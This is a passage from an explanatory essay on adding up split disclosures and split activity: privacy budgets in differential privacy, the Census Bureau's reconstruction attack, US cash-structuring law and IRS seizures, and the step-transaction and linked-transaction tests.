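Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, turns this into a budget. Take two versions of a database that differ only in the record of one person, Ms Lee. The publisher adds random noise so that any given result is almost as likely with one version as with the other. A release method M has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair of databases D and D′ and every set S of possible results:

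P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

For a simple count, noise that averages about 1/ε in size is enough. With ε = 0.1, the count is off by about 10 on average, and the result can multiply anyone's odds about Ms Lee by at most e^0.1, or 1.105. A reader who knew everyone else's record and gave her a 50% chance of having the disease would end up at 52.5% at most. This limit holds whatever else the reader knows, so the publisher doesn't have to guess which other pieces an adversary holds, as an agency making a mosaic claim does.

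The total loss from separate releases is at most the sum of their epsilons. If one release can multiply the odds by up to e^ε₁ and another by up to e^ε₂, together they can multiply them by up to e^(ε₁+ε₂). A publisher can therefore fix a total in advance, subtract each release's epsilon from it and stop when none is left. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing up a sum of money, since allotting more to one table makes that table more accurate and leaves less for the rest.

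The simple sum is pessimistic, because it assumes that every release leaks as much as it can and in the same direction. In fact the noise sometimes points towards the truth and sometimes away from it. Murtagh and Vadhan (2018), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, credit a tighter bound to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan. If the publisher accepts a small probability δ′ that the guarantee fails, the total for k releases is:

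ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Take 100 releases with ε = 0.1 each and δ′ = 10^-5, or one in 100,000:

Simple total: 100 × 0.1 = 10

Tighter total: 0.1 × √(200 × 11.51) + 10 × 0.105 ≈ 4.80 + 1.05 = 5.85

The formula's main term grows with the square root of the number of releases, so the formula gives a lower figure than the simple total only when there are many releases. For ten releases, the simple total is 1 and the formula gives 1.62, so the publisher would use the simple total.

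Even 5.85 allows the odds to rise about 350-fold, which would take the reader from 50% to 99.7%. This measures the mosaic effect in the worst case, where a hundred releases that each reveal next to nothing about Ms Lee could together practically settle the question. Better mathematics can't remove the effect, because *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) calculates exactly how fast the guarantee can weaken and constructs release methods that do weaken at that rate.

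### The Census Bureau attacks its own tables

The US Census Bureau tried reconstruction on real records. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single blocks. Its main protection was swapping, which exchanges the locations of some households before staff compile the tables. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and used software to search for individual records that would produce exactly those numbers. Each record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with a single resident, one table showed that the resident was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic.

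With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one set of records fitted the tables for 70% of inhabited blocks, which held 97 million people. An attacker can confirm this from public data alone, and so knows that those records match the Bureau's confidential file as it stood after swapping. An earlier run without two of the tables had determined the records of 82.9 million people, so adding those two exposed another 14.3 million, a kind of figure that mosaic claims lack.

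The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers matched them to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They then checked the race and ethnicity they had inferred against people's real census answers. The inferences were correct for 68 million people, or 41% of the matches, when the researchers used commercial data from around 2010. They were correct for 208 million, or 78%, with an ideal list drawn from the census itself.

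Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how much any two reconstructions could differ. With ages in bands, they could not differ at all in the solved blocks, and could differ in at most 20.1% of records nationally. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, then argued that reconstructing age groups was so easy that it amounted to looking up tables. They may be right to dispute the Bureau's claim that new technology had created the risk, but it is not reassuring that the attack needs only simple arithmetic.

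Their stronger objection is that many of the matches were guesswork. By their count, just 17.4% of people are the only person of their sex and age group in their block, and for anyone else the attacker has to pick a name at random from several. (Abowd and colleagues put the share at 44%, using exact ages as well as finer bands.) The inferences about race also depend heavily on neighbours' tendency to resemble each other. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, got comparable results from ordinary statistical inference and called the method a "non-attack". In the Bureau's own figures, guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block was right for 46% of matches with the commercial data, more often than the reconstruction was, and for 77% with the ideal list. The headline totals of 68 million and 208 million are therefore poor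 measures of what the tables disclosed.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the attack should be compared with what a stranger could infer if the census had left the person out. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are white, so a stranger can guess a resident's race with some confidence whether or not that resident filled in the form, and the census has disclosed nothing about that person in particular. The researchers therefore looked at people who differed from the majority in their block, for whom guessing the majority is always wrong, and who were the only person there of their sex and age. The solved blocks contained 3.4 million such people, and the reconstruction was correct for 95% of them. This is good evidence of disclosure, but about far fewer people than the headline totals suggest.

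The Bureau's experiment is weaker evidence of harm, because it measured what an attacker could learn. Muralidhar and Ruggles say nobody has ever documented a case of someone identifying a real person from these tables, though that doesn't prove it never happened. How much a disclosure matters also depends on the fact and the person. Many people wouldn't mind a stranger learning their race, but Abowd and colleagues point out that other tables could reveal whether a child is adopted or a couple is in a same-sex marriage.

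### How large a total to allow

The Census Bureau switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census. According to Muralidhar and Ruggles, it began with an ε of 4.2 and ended at 39.91 for data on individuals, after users complained that trial versions were inaccurate. The formal guarantee is almost empty at that level, because e^39.91 is about 2 × 10^17. Abowd and colleagues nevertheless found that the 2020 system defeated their reconstruction attack. The two findings are compatible because ε limits the worst case, and a particular attack may do far less well. The mathematics can add up the privacy losses, but someone still has to decide how much privacy to give up for accuracy. In this case, the decision largely favored the users who wanted accuracy.

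In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned adding noise. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the indiscriminate use of noise had "undermined confidence in the department's products". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that new products will rely on publishing less detail or, as a last resort, withholding figures. Abowd was among those who signed a protest against the ban, and the brewery example comes from that protest. An exact total has no finite ε, however broad the category, because changing one record can make the published number impossible. The Bureau therefore can't keep a running account of this kind for its new tables.

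### Publishers without a shared ledger

To keep such an account, a publisher needs a defined secret, a release method whose probabilities it knows, and a single ledger of everything that anyone releases about that secret. The ledger is the hardest to arrange. Suppose ten health agencies hold records on the same patients and each limits itself to an ε of 1. Even if every agency stays within its limit, the total for a patient on all ten lists can reach 10. One agency's releases can multiply the odds on a guess about that patient by at most 2.7, but all ten agencies' releases together can multiply them by up to about 22,000. An outsider can add up the epsilons if the agencies publish them, but nobody has the authority to stop an eleventh agency from releasing more. If any agency publishes exact figures, the total is no longer finite. Similarly, if four separate offices had each published one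 of the brewery totals, none would have had a reason to withhold its figure.

Even the Census Bureau lacks a single ledger for its own data. According to its guide to the 2026 order, outside researchers, and staff writing papers under their own names, may use other methods of protection. Companies that release AI models independently don't share a ledger either, and it may not be possible to add up their models' capabilities at all.

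A publisher that has used up its budget can't restore it by waiting, because the statistics it has published stay public.

### Which conditions state secrets meet

Some state secrets are well defined, such as whether the FBI has a file on a particular informant, but many mosaic claims name no particular secret. State secrets almost never meet the condition about the release method, because officials decide document by document and nobody can say how likely they would have been to release the same papers if the secret had been different. Adding random errors to a memo or a treaty would defeat the purpose of releasing it, so officials black out passages instead, and the blanks can show readers where to look. An agency could keep a ledger of its own releases, but it would miss leaks, disclosures by other governments and whatever a journalist like Morland finds in a library. Differential privacy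 can disregard such outside knowledge only because it adds noise.

When officials can name the secret, they can still measure the harm crudely by counting the possible answers left after each disclosure. In the vaccine warehouse example, suppose the first list gives 64 addresses, the haulage routes reduce the possible sites to 16, and the list of refrigerated goods reduces them to one. An agency could decide to always leave at least ten possible sites, and so release the routes but withhold the list of goods. A judge could check that count, but it would still depend on an assumption about what readers already know. Someone who had heard which state the vaccine was in might need only the routes to find the warehouse.

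## How does the law against splitting cash deposits work, and whom has it caught?

The Bank Secrecy Act, passed in 1970, has required US financial institutions to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s so that the government can detect crime. Cash is much easier to add up than facts, and counting it has caused little trouble. The much harder problems have been determining why a customer made several small deposits instead of a large one, and deciding what to do with people who wanted to avoid the report but had committed no other crime.

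### The report on large cash transactions

Congress left the threshold to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the threshold would have reached about $72,880 by 2023 if it had kept up with inflation.

When someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, the bank checks that person's identity, records whose money it is and sends FinCEN an electronic form with 57 fields. Banks and other institutions filed 20.5 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Banks may exempt some regular customers but seldom do. The larger banks that GAO interviewed generally said that exempting a customer took more time and money than filing, and carried more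 risk of breaking the rules. One exemption covers the roughly 6,000 companies listed on the main stock exchanges, while the reports for 2023 named nearly 11 million businesses.

In 1987, the Treasury added the aggregate test (31 CFR 1010.313 in the eCFR) to deal with customers who split their cash. Casinos have a separate rule.

A bank adds together only the cash it knows to be one person's. FinCEN once considered a customer who gave cash to one agent of a money transmitter and then, on the same day, gave $7,000 to another agent to send to the same recipient. Neither agent knew of the other transaction, but the company knew of both, and the rule depends on what the institution knows. FinCEN also lets banks presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate customers, but a bank that finds they are not run independently must add their cash together. In one such case, a person owned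 three businesses and regularly paid one company's bills from another's account.

A bank's knowledge also depends on what its staff ask. GAO found that some banks record the name of everyone who brings in cash, others start at a figure such as $500, and three large banks don't ask until a transaction passes $10,000. Suppose a courier deposits $9,000 into each of three people's accounts at different branches. A bank that takes every name can see that one person brought in $27,000, and can say it reported everything it knew. A bank that takes no names below $10,000 can also say this, even though it saw only three unrelated deposits.

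### What the structuring offence adds

The aggregate test misses cash that people spread over several days or several banks. If three friends each take $9,000 of one person's cash to a different bank on the same day, no bank has to file a report.

The structuring offence has no such limits, because the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (31 CFR 1010.100(xx)) depends on purpose. It covers people who act together or on someone else's behalf, so the three friends are also guilty if they share the purpose. Even one deposit can be structuring, as when someone who has $12,000 deposits $9,500 and keeps the rest in a drawer to avoid the report.

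The criminal statute, 31 U.S.C. 5324, also forbids causing a bank to omit a report or file a false one, and helping someone else to structure. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the text at govinfo, or ten if the person structures while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The government may also confiscate the money. Confiscation mattered far more than the prison term for most of the people in this section, because prosecutors never charged them.

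### How splitting became a crime

The Bank Secrecy Act originally placed the duty to report on banks and did not mention customers who split their cash. Prosecutors tried to use general criminal statutes against these customers, and the appeals courts disagreed about whether they could. In *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had helped turn about $185,000 in cash into cashier's cheques of less than $10,000 each, bought from several banks. The court reasoned that he had caused the banks to conceal a large transaction from the government. In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), the First Circuit overturned the conviction of a man who had bought $100,000 of cashier's cheques in amounts below the threshold. The judges held that a person can't be imprisoned for breaking an unwritten rule, and neither the Act nor the regulations prohibited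 customers from splitting their purchases.

Both courts had a reasonable argument, since Tobon-Builes had defeated the purpose of the Act and Anzalone could not have learned from reading it that he was committing a crime. Congress settled the matter in October 1986 by writing a ban on structuring into law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived chapter of its manual for prosecutors, explains that drug traffickers were laundering money by structuring and that several appeals courts did not consider it criminal.

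The new law left open how much a defendant had to know. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino's staff told him they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000. They then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques, each for just under $10,000. He clearly knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them, but he said he hadn't known that avoiding them this way was a crime.

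In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled for Ratzlaf by five votes to four. The penalty provision applied only to people who acted "willfully", and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that this word had to require more than an intent to evade the report. The government therefore had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Ginsburg argued that splitting cash is not so obviously wicked that everyone must know it is a crime. A person might split cash to hide wealth from burglars or a former spouse, and taxpayers often make one gift on December 31 and another to the same person on January 1 so that each falls within a year's tax-free allowance. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought that people who know of a reporting duty and work to defeat it are hardly innocent.

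Agents had generally not gathered evidence of what defendants knew about the law, so after the ruling the department had to drop many pending cases, and many people whom juries had already convicted petitioned the courts. Congress responded within months by removing the willfulness requirement from structuring cases, effective September 23, 1994.

Since then the government has had to prove that the defendant split the cash, knew that banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and intended to avoid the report. This protects someone who has never heard of the report, but not a shopkeeper who knows about it and assumes that customers are free to stay below the limit, as they are with many other thresholds.

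### Proving a purpose from a row of deposits

The government can rarely observe a person's purpose directly, so it infers it from bank records. The best evidence of how it does this is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The auditors examined cases in which the IRS seized money mainly for structuring, and for 235 of these cases they had documents showing how agents justified the seizure.

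The agents listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89% of these documents, transactions on consecutive days in 86%, and several transactions on the same day in 64%. In 40%, they also cited bank employees, such as a teller who remembered a customer taking back some cash after learning that the deposit would exceed $10,000.

A teller's account of this kind is much stronger evidence than the pattern alone. To see why, suppose that a region has 10,000 cash businesses and that 1% of them structure. Suppose also that 90% of the structurers, but only 3% of the honest businesses, show a run of deposits just under $10,000. These figures are invented, but they are generous to the investigators. The run of deposits then picks out:

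100 × 0.90 = 90 structurers

9,900 × 0.03 = 297 honest businesses

90 ÷ (90 + 297) ≈ 23%

So more than three-quarters of the businesses with a suspicious pattern are honest, because there are so many more honest businesses overall. Now suppose tellers have seen 30% of the structurers take back cash after hearing about the form, and 0.5% of the honest businesses do so for some other reason. Then 27 structurers and one or two honest businesses have both the pattern and the incident, so a business with both is about 95% likely to be a structurer.

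The law requires different amounts of proof at different stages. To seize an account, agents need a judge to find probable cause, which courts have never defined as a percentage. To keep the money in a civil case, the government must show that structuring is more likely than not. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the invented example, a pattern alone would fall well short of the civil standard, but a judge might still think it enough for a seizure.

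Some of the records that TIGTA reviewed also contained evidence that weakened the case against the customer. In 29% of the documents, the customer had made some transactions above $10,000, which would be odd for someone trying to avoid reports. In 37%, the bank had already added same-day transactions together and filed a report, so the government had the information the customer was supposedly hiding. Investigators call this "imperfect structuring". It can still be a crime, because the customer usually doesn't know about the report, but it is hard to see what harm it does.

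### What banks tell the government

Investigators often learn about these patterns from the banks. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports. A bank must file one when transactions involve at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a customer designed them to avoid a cash report. Unlike the reports on large cash transactions, these require the bank to judge its customer's intent, and the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

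GAO found that financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in these reports in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Caution probably inflates the number. Banks risk a penalty if they overlook a structurer, but they risk very little by reporting an honest grocer, because federal law protects them from lawsuits over the report. In the invented example, a bank that reported every business with the pattern would file 387 reports to catch 90 structurers, and its regulator would probably not object.

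That might be tolerable if the reports only started an inquiry. In the years before 2014, however, they often led quickly to a seizure.

### The seizures

From fiscal year 2012 to 2015, the IRS used civil forfeiture to seize assets worth $130.6 million in 649 investigations based mainly on structuring. Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against the property, so the government can take the money without convicting anyone. TIGTA randomly sampled the investigations from the first three years and checked where the money had come from.

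| Source of the money | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Illegal source, or connected with other illegal activity | 26 |
| Lawful source, with a tax violation | 21 |
| Lawful source, no offence found except the alleged structuring | 231 |
| Auditors could not tell | 23 |
| Total | 301 |

In the 231 cases without another offence, the owners lost $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the owners with lawful money were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS said its seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, but TIGTA concluded that the IRS had not run it that way. One reason may have been that some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hits", in which agents seized an account soon after spotting a pattern, negotiated a settlement and moved on.

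The Institute for Justice's *Treasury Inspector General* (2017), from a libertarian law firm that had campaigned against the seizures, emphasises that 91% of the cases with a known source involved lawful money. The figure is damning for the programme, but it doesn't mean that 91% of all structurers are otherwise innocent, because the sample contained only cases in which structuring was the main ground for seizure. Agents with good evidence of drug dealing would often have had a stronger charge to rely on. The auditors also worked from case files, which wouldn't reveal a tax crime if investigators had looked only at bank records. In 39 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, the owners said they had wanted to keep their finances from the government.

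Most of the people whom the IRS caught had probably broken the law against structuring, and apparently no other. In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62%, the owner knew that transactions above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted to deliberately staying below that amount. But 59 of the owners did not know about any form, so they had not committed the offence, which requires that knowledge. Agents usually held these interviews before telling the owners that they had lost their money, so the owners had less reason than usual to invent an excuse.

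Some owners had good explanations for keeping their deposits under $10,000. For example, one type of business insurance covers only a limited amount of cash, so a shopkeeper may go to the bank whenever the till approaches $10,000. TIGTA counted 54 cases with explanations of this sort, and found evidence that agents had considered or checked them in only 11. In another 30 cases, owners said that a friend or a bank employee had advised them to stay under $10,000, or that they wanted to avoid bank fees or filling out forms. TIGTA regarded these explanations as reasonable too, but some of them are not defences. A shopkeeper who makes small deposits to avoid the paperwork is still breaking the law, because the statute forbids splitting deposits to avoid the report, whatever the reason.

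The procedure made it hard for owners to protect themselves. Agents rarely interviewed owners before the seizure, so the judge who approved it had usually seen only the government's account of the deposits. In 110 interviews, agents mentioned the seizure only at the end, and in another 60 they did not mention it at all. They told only five of the 229 owners about rights such as the right to remain silent. IRS procedures required such a warning in tax investigations but not in structuring investigations. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a deal over the seized money.

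Law enforcement agencies also had a financial interest in these forfeitures. State and local police forces that helped with a case could ask for a share of the proceeds, and by September 2015 they had received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited to the government. A shop with money in the bank is an easier source of funds than a drug trafficker because police don't have to track it down, but these figures don't show that money motivated any particular seizure.

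Only one of the 252 owners whose money was lawful took the case as far as a judge's decision. She was trying to recover $59,675.03 from an account at Fifth Third Bank in Michigan. She won because the government had missed a 90-day deadline for filing its complaint, and no judge decided whether she had structured her deposits. Most of the other owners had little reason to continue, since a lawyer could easily cost more than they stood to recover.

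The case of Randy and Karen Sowers, dairy farmers in Maryland, became better known. They sold milk and ice cream at farmers' markets, often for cash, and kept their deposits below $10,000 after a bank teller told them that larger ones required a form. In 2012 the IRS seized about $63,000 from their account. They gave up $29,500 in a settlement, and the government returned it in 2016, after the case had attracted attention in Congress. The statute requires intent to avoid the form, and the Sowerses probably had it, but it is much less clear what anyone gained from the seizure.

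### Limits on the IRS

On October 17, 2014, the IRS announced internally that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone unless exceptional circumstances justified it. A few days later, the *New York Times* reported on the seizures. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. The number of investigations with such seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and it dropped to 22 in 2015.

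The IRS never conceded that the seizures were unlawful, and it was right. As the IRS explained, the statute let the government forfeit structured money "irrespective of whether the property was derived from an illegal source". The agency still sent about 1,860 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back, and had received 454 petitions by the time of TIGTA's audit. TIGTA thought the IRS should have returned the money to the 231 owners in the audit's sample without asking them to petition, because some people would be reluctant to deal with the government again.

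Congress turned the policy into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. It must try to notify the owner within 30 days. An owner who asks is entitled to a prompt hearing, and gets the property back unless a court finds probable cause for both the structuring and the connection with another crime.

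These limits address the worst abuses, but they apply only to the IRS. The Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, can still rely on the older rule. The limits also do not change section 5324, so a prosecutor can still charge a farmer who deposited lawful money in small amounts to avoid a reporting form.

### How much use are the reports?

The offence exists to ensure that large cash transactions are reported, so it matters whether anyone reads the reports. Financial institutions filed more than 167 million reports from fiscal year 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's main search portal during that period, according to GAO. Some agencies also download the reports to their own systems. Counting both routes, GAO found that in 2023 agencies opened fewer than 3% of the reports from the previous ten years.

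GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60% replied. From the replies, it estimates that 96% had used cash reports in the previous three years and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Investigators mostly search the reports for the names of people they already suspect. In a tax case, a report can show that a shop took in more cash than it declared. In a laundering case, it can lead to a bank account that investigators did not know about.

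A low reading rate is less of a criticism than it sounds, because the police look up particular names and can't know in advance which ones they will need. The access records can also undercount or overcount reading. An investigator can read some of a report's details on the search page without opening it, which leaves no record, and can also download 5,000 reports at once without reading any.

Two other findings are harder for the reports' defenders to answer. GAO estimates that 64% of the agencies could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead. And the tax agency's criminal investigators, who unusually keep track, opened an average of about 35 cases a year from cash reports between 2020 and 2022. With roughly 18 million filings a year, that is about one new case for every half a million reports. (Other agencies may open cases from them too, but hardly any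 keep count.)

Officials also argue that the cash reports are useful partly because criminals try to evade them. A trafficker who could deposit $200,000 at once without a report would do so. Because of the threshold, the trafficker has to make dozens of small deposits or recruit helpers, and a bank may notice and file a suspicious activity report. This is plausible, and GAO's counts would not capture any such effect, but nobody seems to have measured it. The argument would also support a higher threshold, since a trafficker would still have to split $200,000 if the threshold were $30,000.

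Agencies also open some kinds of report much more often than others. In 2023 agencies other than the FBI opened 9.8% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, but only 2.7% of those from banks and similar institutions. The least-read reports included those about grocery shops, restaurants and petrol stations, the same sorts of business that the IRS was seizing money from a decade earlier.

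### Should avoiding a report be a crime in itself?

If people could legally avoid a reporting duty by going to the bank twice, the duty would be close to voluntary, and the people with the most to hide would be the first to avoid it. Requiring proof of another crime wouldn't solve this, because investigators may have needed the missing report to find that crime. Honest customers can comply easily, since the bank fills out the form and they only have to show identification and wait a few minutes. Blackmun's view in *Ratzlaf* is quite persuasive for someone like Ratzlaf, who spent an afternoon being driven from bank to bank.

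It is less persuasive for the Sowerses. They learned of the threshold in passing from a bank teller, and many people would take such a remark as advice. Lawful ways to stay below a threshold are so common that an ordinary person has little reason to suspect this one is illegal. The harm is also very small when the money is lawful. If the government opens about one report in twenty, and an even smaller share of those on shops, it loses almost nothing when one report on a dairy farm is missing.

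Before an investigation, honest structurers look the same as criminals, which is a good reason to let the government investigate suspicious patterns. This is also the usual argument against making exceptions for them, but it is a weak reason to take a family's savings after an investigation has found nothing besides the structuring. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), where a man had tried to leave the country without declaring $357,144 in lawful cash. The Court accepted that he had committed a crime but held that confiscating all of the money would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine, reasoning that his offence had deprived the government only of information.

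Much of the injustice therefore came from the penalty and the procedure, and legislators could have fixed both while keeping the offence. A modest fine for a first case involving lawful money would have preserved most of the incentive to comply. A warning letter might have worked even better, because it would have told honest customers about a rule they may not have known and made it hard for anyone who carried on to claim ignorance. *Ratzlaf* offered a cruder version of the same protection. It would have shielded people who did not know the rule from prosecution, but it also helped professional launderers who could credibly deny knowing it.

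### The rules at the end of 2026

The government has since become more doubtful about reports on ordinary businesses. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators told banks that transactions at or near $10,000 do not on their own require a suspicious activity report. A bank has to report only if it has reason to suspect that the customer designed the transactions to avoid the cash report. It also doesn't have to record why it decided not to file. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, Treasury Under Secretary Hurley called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary. Banks may still keep filing these reports, because the guidance explicitly leaves the underlying rules unchanged, and the examiners' manual had already warned banks against assuming structuring.

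FinCEN has instead expanded reporting along part of the Mexican border. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires money services businesses in selected postal districts of eight Texas and New Mexico counties to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. It runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. Section 5324 also covers evasion of such orders, so someone in El Paso who sends $1,800 home in two payments of $900 to avoid a report may be committing a federal crime. The order would not apply to the same payments in Dallas. Many people send sums of this size abroad, and probably few of them have heard of the order.

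Congress is considering a bill, *H.R. 1799* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), that would raise the national reporting threshold from $10,000 to $30,000. A House committee approved it by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to the ICBA (2026), which represents community banks. The bill's sponsor predicts that it would cut the compliance burden on banks and credit unions by 60 to 80% (Office of Rep. Loudermilk, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*). GAO estimates that fully adjusting the threshold for inflation would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014.

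Another Treasury idea is to consider how long a bank has known its customer when setting the threshold, PYMNTS reported in September. This would suit a farmer who has used the same branch for twenty years. But it would also make it harder for customers to know their own threshold, and the structuring offence depends on that knowledge.

On November 9, 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2020 plan to lower a different threshold. Banks must keep records of money transfers of $3,000 or more and pass certain information to the next institution. The plan would have reduced the figure to $250 for transfers into or out of the country. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that the agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them near-identical form letters. Some warned that a lower threshold would drive people who send money to their families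 towards services with less oversight, which might have left the government with less information.

Convictions for structuring are now rare. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a Syracuse University research centre that compiles federal enforcement data, had recorded four under section 5324 for fiscal year 2026 as of July, with about three months of the year left. The centre generally classifies a case by its most important charge, so its count would miss a trafficker convicted of both money laundering and structuring. Prosecutors who can prove that the cash came from drugs have good reason to lead with the laundering charge, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

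## Which other tests do laws use to add up split activity?

Banks simply add up one day's cash, while the structuring offence depends on why the customer split it. People can get under many other legal thresholds by dividing something, and most of the laws that try to stop them use a test somewhere between simple addition and an inquiry into motive. Each test needs a link that makes several acts count as one. A narrow link, such as a signed contract, is easy to avoid, but a broad one, such as a shared effect on a landscape, can cover people who have never met.

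### Steps in a single plan

American courts may treat several formally separate steps as one transaction for tax purposes. They developed this step-transaction doctrine from Supreme Court decisions of the 1930s. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's example of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. A court can ignore the unnecessary stops.

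Suppose Ann wants to give her son $38,000. In 2026 an American can give any one person up to $19,000 without it counting towards gift tax. So she gives $19,000 to her son and $19,000 to a friend, who passes it on to him a week later. An IRS memorandum lists three tests that courts use as alternatives, and the result for Ann can depend on which one a court applies.

The binding-commitment test combines the steps only if someone was already legally bound to take the later ones when Ann took the first. A friend who merely nods isn't legally bound, so Ann's plan would work. The mutual-interdependence test combines the steps if the first would have been "fruitless" without the rest. Ann had no reason to give this friend $19,000 unless the money reached her son, so the plan would probably fail. The end-result test combines the steps if they were "prearranged parts of a single transaction" that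 the parties intended from the outset. Ann planned all of them, so the plan would certainly fail.

The end-result test concerns only the intention to complete the whole. Someone who splits $27,000 into three deposits for fear of burglars intended from the start to bank the full sum. A court that applied this test to cash would add up the deposits, although the structuring offence would not apply. Having another reason for the steps doesn't always help a taxpayer either. In an opinion reprinted by Tax Notes, a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to a company despite its argument that its business purposes ruled the doctrine out.

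California Tax Lawyer (2002) illustrates the binding-commitment test with a case about McDonald's. In 1973 the owners of a group of its restaurants exchanged them for McDonald's shares, and within months they sold almost all the shares. McDonald's wanted the exchange and the sale treated as one transaction, in effect a cash purchase of the restaurants, which would give it larger deductions. The IRS wanted them treated as separate, which would make the exchange a tax-free merger. The Tax Court agreed with the IRS because the owners had never promised to sell. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1982 because the owners had wanted cash all along and would not have agreed to the merger without a way to get it.

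Most courts consider the binding-commitment test too rigid, and the Tax Court has warned that insisting on it would make the doctrine ineffective. Taxpayers would avoid it by leaving their plans unwritten. The interdependence test is only somewhat harder to avoid. In the U.S. Tax Court case *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, landowners had agreed to sell three parcels at a discount to a conservation charity, with a separate option for each. The IRS argued that the owners could not take charitable deductions because the sales were interdependent. It lost because the charity could have bought any one parcel without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided.

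The landowners may well have had good reasons for the three options, but anyone who wants to defeat the interdependence test can also give each piece some use of its own. The end-result test would catch this, but a court applying it must work out what people intended years earlier. Taxpayers also often can't tell in advance which of the three tests a judge will choose.

### Payments that appear to be linked

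Staff at a shop or currency exchange can't determine a customer's intent as a court can, so anti-money-laundering rules rely on links between transactions that staff can see. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. *Recommendation 10*, as published by the FATF's Caribbean affiliate (CFATF), requires financial institutions to check the identity of one-off customers whose transactions exceed 15,000 dollars or euros. Several operations that "appear to be linked" count as one transaction toward that threshold.

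The EU's 2024 regulation sets a general threshold of €10,000 for these checks, with lower ones for some sectors. It defines linked transactions as those with "identical or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics" over a specific period, which could cover many transactions. *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships, occasional transactions* (2026), from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), lists signs that transactions are linked, which firms should consider. These include customers who are relatives or business partners, customers who arrive together, payments from the same internet address or device, and payments towards the same purchase. Firms should look across a rolling month for currency exchange and money transfers. Other firms choose a short period that suits their business.

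A firm only has to use information it has or ought to have, and need not question customers just to find links. This is similar to the American rule about what a bank knows, but broader, because it can combine activity by different people on different days.

The British tax authority's handbook for its inspectors, *When customer due diligence is required*, gives examples from the similar British rules. One is a customer who changes £5,000 on each of five days. Each exchange is well below the €15,000 threshold for that business, but the total of £25,000 is well above it. Another is a buyer of alcohol who gets a separate invoice for each brand of beer and pays them all in cash, although the delivery notes show that everything arrived on the same day. The handbook also describes customers who pay off one large invoice in cash instalments as small as £20. The invoice links these payments, and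 no time limit applies.

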